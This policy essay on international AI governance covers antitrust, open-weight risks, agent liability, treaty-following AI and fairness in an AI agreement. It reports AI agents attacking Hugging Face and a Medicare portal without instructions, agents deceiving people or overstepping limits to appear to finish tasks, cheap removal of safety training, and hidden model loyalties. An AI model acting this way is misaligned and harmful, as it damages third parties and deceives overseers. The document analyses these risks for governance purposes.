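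On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement. The law allows each company to decide on its own to slow down, and it allows companies to jointly ask the government for new rules.

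An agreement might break competition law even if the intentions behind it were good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competition law does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could let the largest companies protect themselves from smaller rivals in the name of safety.

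A treaty would mostly avoid the problem of competition law, since companies that slow down because a law requires it have not conspired with one another. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when companies try to agree on restraint without governments.

### Small groups and published models

A small group does not have to train a powerful model if someone else publishes one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. They still trail the best publicly available models by some months, and are further behind the models that companies have not released.

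A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it for misuse and block the users responsible. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic closed their accounts. If the hackers had used an open-weight model, there would have been no accounts to close. Today's best open-weight models are probably at least as capable as that version of Claude.

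People can also remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 training Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to stop refusing harmful requests (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, but it is getting old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of Anthropic's risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that already exist. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by only months, one may be as capable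 as Opus 5.5 in 2027.

Because nobody can recall a published model, an agreement would have to require tests before publication. Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing biology. But the models could still use such information if somebody included it in a question. This method may also work less well for cyberattacks, since finding a software flaw takes much the same skills as fixing it.

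### Who is to blame when an agent acts without instructions?

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They spent roughly two and a half days inside the platform's systems or trying to enter them, and accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

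Either motive fits what evaluators had seen before. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

In another incident, which crossed a border, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An incident channel between governments would have helped only if OpenAI had first told the US government. Under the rules on state responsibility, the United States is not responsible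 for what OpenAI's agent does. Australia would have to show that the US government itself had failed to take reasonable care, and there is little agreement on what that means for AI agents.

For now, the company is the easiest party to hold to account. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If he is right, the fault lies in how OpenAI ran its tests, even though nobody ordered an attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

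*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Other companies do have the problem. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. But a problem is easier to foresee when it is common across the industry.

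California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The European Commission may act too. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, so the Commission may have no power over agents that escape during a test. The Act would then not cover the experiments that caused the harm, though it would still cover the chatbots that companies sell.

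Investigators will need much more than the company's own account. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An international agreement would need to give investigators similar rights, because otherwise a government could blame any deliberate attack on a runaway AI agent.

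The answer changes if the agent works for a government. A state is responsible for what its own bodies do, even when they exceed their orders, and its intentions usually do not matter. But under the International Law Commission's commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi think this requirement is easy to meet, since a person will normally have set up or instructed the agent. They recommend that treaties say explicitly that states are responsible for their AI agents, so that no government can use the doubt as an excuse.

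### Agents built to obey the law

Fines and lawsuits deter people and companies because they have something to lose. An AI agent has no career or bank account and does not fear prison. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, therefore propose building agents to refuse illegal actions, even ones their users want. The law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. An agent would have to pass a test of how reliably it obeys the law before being deployed for the most sensitive government work.

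The proposal concentrates on governments because lawsuits are a weak check on them. Officials often have legal immunity, and the state can pay any damages they owe. In the past, a government that wanted to break the law needed people to help, and some would refuse while others might tell a journalist. An AI agent loyal only to its user would do neither, which removes that protection.

Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to treaties. States would agree on a text, and their AI agents would refuse any action that violated it. Two rivals might, for example, forbid their agents to attack each other's power grids. Each could then worry less about accidents and about officials who ignored the rules, and they might need fewer intrusive inspections.

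The agents would have to interpret the treaty correctly. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that a model can judge whether an action is legal before taking it. Even a model with this ability may favour its own government's reading of an unclear clause, as government lawyers do. A hostile state could also flood the internet with false accounts of how countries apply the treaty, hoping that agents would learn from them. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow.

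In a large group of agents, each may judge its own small task to be legal although the combined result is not. One could search for a weakness, another could write a program, and a third could run it without knowing its purpose. Hundreds of agents took part in July's attack, so testing agents one at a time would not be enough.

Companies might also blame the agent. Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge feared that giving AI systems legal duties might draw attention away from their developers (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is safer on this point because it treats agents as software and uses the law on human agents as a guide to the harms that designers should prevent. Treaty-following AI does not give agents legal duties either, so states would remain responsible.

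A more basic objection is that a state can remove the constraint from its own systems. If three researchers could strip a model's safeguards for less than $200, an intelligence service could do the same to a model it controls. It could also show inspectors an obedient model while running an unconstrained one in a hidden data centre or through a private company. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge this problem. Inspectors might check that the model on a declared computer matches an approved version, but that would bring back much of the inspection the idea was meant to avoid.

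Governments might also want an emergency override, because generals would not want to depend on agents that pause to check their actions against a treaty when the enemy's agents do not. But if an override exists, rivals must assume that somebody will use it. Treaty-following agents would therefore help most against accidents and disobedient officials, and least against a government that has decided to cheat. Reducing accidental breaches would still be useful, because it would make deliberate ones easier to recognise.

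### If prevention fails

All these methods assume that people can tell what an AI system is doing and correct it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens to governance if prevention fails and a superintelligence exists. The paper considers a favourable case, in which people give the system a limited role in government, and applies six tests:

- whether its authority is legitimate
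- whether people can hold it to account
- whether they can correct it or shut it down
- whether they can contest its decisions, so that it does not dominate them
- whether it stays within its assigned role
- whether the arrangement survives stress

The arrangement fails structurally on four of the six tests. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, by keeping the system within its role and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two need new political theory. In one, citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and in the other, they would live under a power they could never match, even if it treated them well.

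The tests are demanding, since a proposal must pass all of them, and Rost accepts that today's central banks and courts do not do so perfectly. A government might also accept an authority it could not fully understand if the alternative were a war. But Rost identifies a practical danger that exists however strict the tests are. Courts, auditors and legislatures normally act as separate checks, so one can catch what another misses. If they all rely on the same ability to understand the AI system, they could all fail at once. An international agency that used one superintelligence to police others would face the same danger, since its inspectors would have no independent way to know whether the system was enforcing the treaty or breaking it.

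## What would make an agreement fair enough to join and keep

Most governments have no leading AI developer to restrain. An agreement would still depend on them to keep forbidden projects off their territory, admit inspectors and join sanctions, and they will probably be more willing to do so if they think the terms are fair.

Fairness can mean three things: a say in the rules, a share of the benefits, and an equal burden of restraint. An agreement can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. A worldwide ban on large training runs would put the same limit on Ethiopia as on the United States, but Ethiopia would have no say if only the United States and China could change the ban.

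### Why unfair terms are hard to enforce

A country with no say in an agreement has to worry that others will later change the rules against it. It may prefer to stay outside, where it could sell land and electricity to developers who want to avoid the limits. A country that gets no benefits from the agreement has little to lose by cheating. If powerful states exempt themselves from the limits, others will be reluctant to punish a violator by giving up trade with it.

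The simple game of two states shows how much benefits could help. A trailing state that values mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3 will comply only if others have at least a two in three chance of catching it. Suppose the agreement also pays that state a benefit worth *b*, which stops if others catch it cheating. Compliance is now worth 2 + *b*. Cheating is worth 4 + *b* if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does, so compliance is the better choice when the chance of detection is at least

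2 / (3 + *b*).

A benefit worth 1 lowers the required chance from two in three to one in two, and a benefit worth 3 lowers it to one in three. A benefit that nobody can take back leaves it at two in three, because the state keeps the benefit either way. Enforcers therefore have a reason to offer only what they can withdraw. The countries receiving the benefit have a reason to prefer one that can't be withdrawn, since otherwise they would depend on the goodwill of whoever could cut them off.

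### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main precedent for a lasting agreement on unequal terms. It has 191 parties and lets five of them keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The others promised never to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

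Governments have mostly kept the promise on peaceful technology. About 30 countries generate nuclear power, many with reactors from foreign suppliers. Disarmament has gone less well. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* points out that every nuclear-armed state is now modernising its weapons, and several are building more. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010, but Gaillot's *Is the NPT too big to fail?* finds both largely unimplemented.

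The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so states without nuclear weapons could press for concessions by threatening not to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for a package that included a stronger review process. Since then they have mostly had to rely on complaining at the treaty's review conferences, held every five years. Countries without leading AI developers might do better to insist that an AI agreement be renewed regularly, although a renewal date would also give a state that wanted to race a convenient time to leave.

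The non-aligned members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of them developing countries, still invoke its unkept promise of nuclear disarmament. In April 2026, Uganda told the latest review conference on their behalf that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament". The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) adds that making the treaty permanent did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently.

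The five nuclear powers forced the removal of language calling on them even to begin disarmament negotiations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Earlier drafts would also have made them present progress reports for discussion in every review cycle. Elbahtimy reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft required them to present reports only once, behind closed doors, with no duty to discuss them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

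The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had, but mainly because of a dispute over Iran. Unfairness has not destroyed the treaty. Chatham House calls the treaty's record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons impressive, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. A country may resent the terms but still prefer them to having neighbours with nuclear weapons.

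The resentment has done more damage to attempts to tighten the rules. In the 1990s the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit more sites at short notice. Brazil has not signed it, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. An AI agreement would be more vulnerable to this kind of refusal, because its members would have to keep lowering compute limits as algorithms improved. Countries that had grudgingly accepted the terms at the start might reject the third or fourth reduction.

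Countries that accept limits also need some safety in return. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) recounts Iran's objection that the final draft left out an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under inspection. Whatever Iran's own violations, other countries will notice that declaring a site to inspectors does not protect it. A register of AI data centres would also give attackers a list of targets, so a fair agreement would have to include a promise that nobody will attack a declared data centre while its owner is cooperating with inspectors.

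### Who would decide

Brazil, a middle power, and Ethiopia, a low-income country, would fare quite differently under the main designs. The table assumes that neither gets special terms.

| | Council of the United States and China | Forethought's joint project | UN body with one vote per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Both powers, by consensus | Shareholders, with 52% held by the United States | A majority of 193 states |
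| Brazil | Bound if it joins, but has no vote | About 0.16% of the equity free of charge; could probably afford a board seat | One vote |
| Ethiopia | Bound if it joins, but has no vote | About 0.11% free of charge; could hardly afford a board seat | One vote |

The free shares come from the 10% of equity that Forethought reserves for countries in good standing, which could include all 193 UN members. These shares may bring money without power. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, but a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project cost that much, 1% would be $10 billion, less than 0.5% of Brazil's yearly economic output but perhaps 8% of Ethiopia's.

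Forethought concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the choice by arguing that the alternative may be a single country deciding everything. That is a reasonable argument for Brazil to accept the project as the better option, but it gives Brazil little reason to help enforce the rules.

A UN body would formally give both countries the most say. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly without the United States or any member of the European Union. For the same reason, the United States would be very unlikely to give such a body authority over its laboratories. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, although the panel is only advisory. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two.

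Under the ozone treaty's compromise, seven richer and seven poorer countries run the fund that helps poorer members comply. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. An AI agreement could similarly require separate majorities of countries with and without leading developers, so that neither group could impose rules on the other. Such votes would be too slow to stop a dangerous training run, but technical staff could order a temporary pause and answer to both groups afterwards.

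Equal burdens are harder to arrange. The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to stop using the main chemicals. That worked because the damage depended on total emissions, and poorer countries emitted little. Extra time would defeat the purpose of a limit on dangerous AI, since a single project anywhere could cause the harm. Poorer countries would have to accept the same limit as everyone else and get compensation in another form.

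### What countries could share

The possible benefits differ in how easily others could withdraw them and how much danger they would spread.

| Benefit | Can others withdraw it? | Danger it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's computers | Yes, at once | Low, if the developer monitors for misuse |
| Finished products, such as medicines or repaired software | Only future ones | Very low |
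| A share of profits, or grants | Only future payments | Low, unless the money buys hidden chips |
| Chips in a monitored data centre | Partly, by stopping new deliveries | Moderate |
| A copy of the model itself | No | High |

Besides access to some models and a share of the profits, Forethought proposes giving countries in good standing a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". Only members would have the right to buy the most advanced chips. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, the free shares would bring Ethiopia about $1.1 billion, or $8 per person, and Brazil about $7 per person. The United States would get about $1,500 per person. It would have paid for its shares, but Ethiopia's government might still consider $8 per person too little in return for giving up advanced AI of its own.

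Companies could also promise money before anyone knows which of them will become extraordinarily rich. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between that level and 1% of world output, and 20% on the next band. A company whose profits reached 2% of world output would owe about $245 billion a year, more than all official development aid in 2024. However, only the company's home courts could make it pay, and its home government might prefer to tax the money itself.

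The main objection to sharing is that it can spread dangerous capabilities. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A model that designs medicines may also help design poisons, so the objection is convincing against handing over copies of the most capable models. It is much weaker against sharing money, finished medicines or access that a developer can monitor and cut off. Refusing to share is also risky, because countries without access would have more reason to rely on open-weight models, which nobody can monitor.

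Security guarantees would require little from the countries that give them, but they are hard to rely on. The Non-Aligned Movement is still asking for a binding promise that nuclear powers will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Forethought's project would promise not to use AI against a country's sovereignty. That promise would be even easier to break without being caught, since the victim of a cyberattack may not be able to prove who did it.

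### China's organisation and the demands of developing countries

Many developing countries have had little part in making rules on AI. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. In a 2025 resolution, the General Assembly partly addressed this by requiring its scientific panel on AI to have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

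China has offered these countries another forum. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The countries included Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Russia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

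Xi Jinping said the organisation answered "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that every nation needs "a seat at the table". But a seat may not bring much influence. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the founding agreement's aims but gives no voting rules and doesn't mention inspections or limits on AI development.

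The benefits announced so far are modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is between seven and eight a year for each member of the Group of 77. The organisation also stands outside the UN, although China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. It could still improve members' bargaining position. Brazil, for example, can ask for better terms from an American-led project if it has a Chinese alternative. The danger is that two rival clubs each reward their own members and neither can inspect the other.

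Developing countries' demands in UN debates go beyond training. The Non-Aligned Movement wants rules against the spread of nuclear weapons to be "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory". If its members apply the same standard to AI, neither a two-power council nor an American majority would satisfy them. They also called for full human control over nuclear weapons, because they fear that nuclear powers will build AI into their command systems. The review conference's first draft referred to human control, but the United Nations reported that the reference was gone by the fourth draft.

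In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls for a UN convention to ensure that the benefits of AGI are distributed equitably worldwide. Neither proposal would oblige any particular country to pay.

### When whoever runs the system stays in power

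Even fair terms are worth little if the people who control the permitted AI can later ignore them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps create. A few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

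An international agreement could make this last danger worse by reducing the number of places that have the most capable AI. The paper recommends testing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities. Wider access conflicts with the aim of limiting who has dangerous capabilities. One way to reconcile the two would be to let other member states, courts and legislatures use the models under supervision, without giving them copies.

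Power can become entrenched without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments will have less reason to serve them. Countries could lose influence over one another in a similar way. The Netherlands can bargain today because others need its chipmaking machines, but it could lose that leverage if AI systems designed a substitute. Ethiopia would have even less to withhold if its benefits under the agreement stopped. Countries with temporary leverage should therefore use it early to obtain lasting safeguards, such as data centres on their own soil and a share in the power to switch off the system.

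Control over chips needs similar protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that one bloc could use deliberate flaws in a chip-licensing device to restrict another bloc's chips. Building the device with one processor from each bloc would make this hard for either bloc to do alone. Other countries could also trust the device if they trusted the two blocs not to collude. If the United States and China governed as a council of two, Brazil might reasonably lack that trust, since they could agree to slow everyone else's chips. A third processor, or inspectors from countries outside both blocs, would make such collusion harder.

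### Whether AI systems are owed fair terms

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that AI systems themselves may be owed fair terms. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Salib and Goldstein argue on practical grounds in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system that can own property and make contracts has something to lose by turning against people. Pope Leo XIV objected on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). His objection is strongest against legal personhood, which a company could use to blame its own AI agent for an attack. It is weaker against a ban on mistreating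 AI systems that may be able to suffer, because the law already protects animals without holding them responsible for what their owners do.
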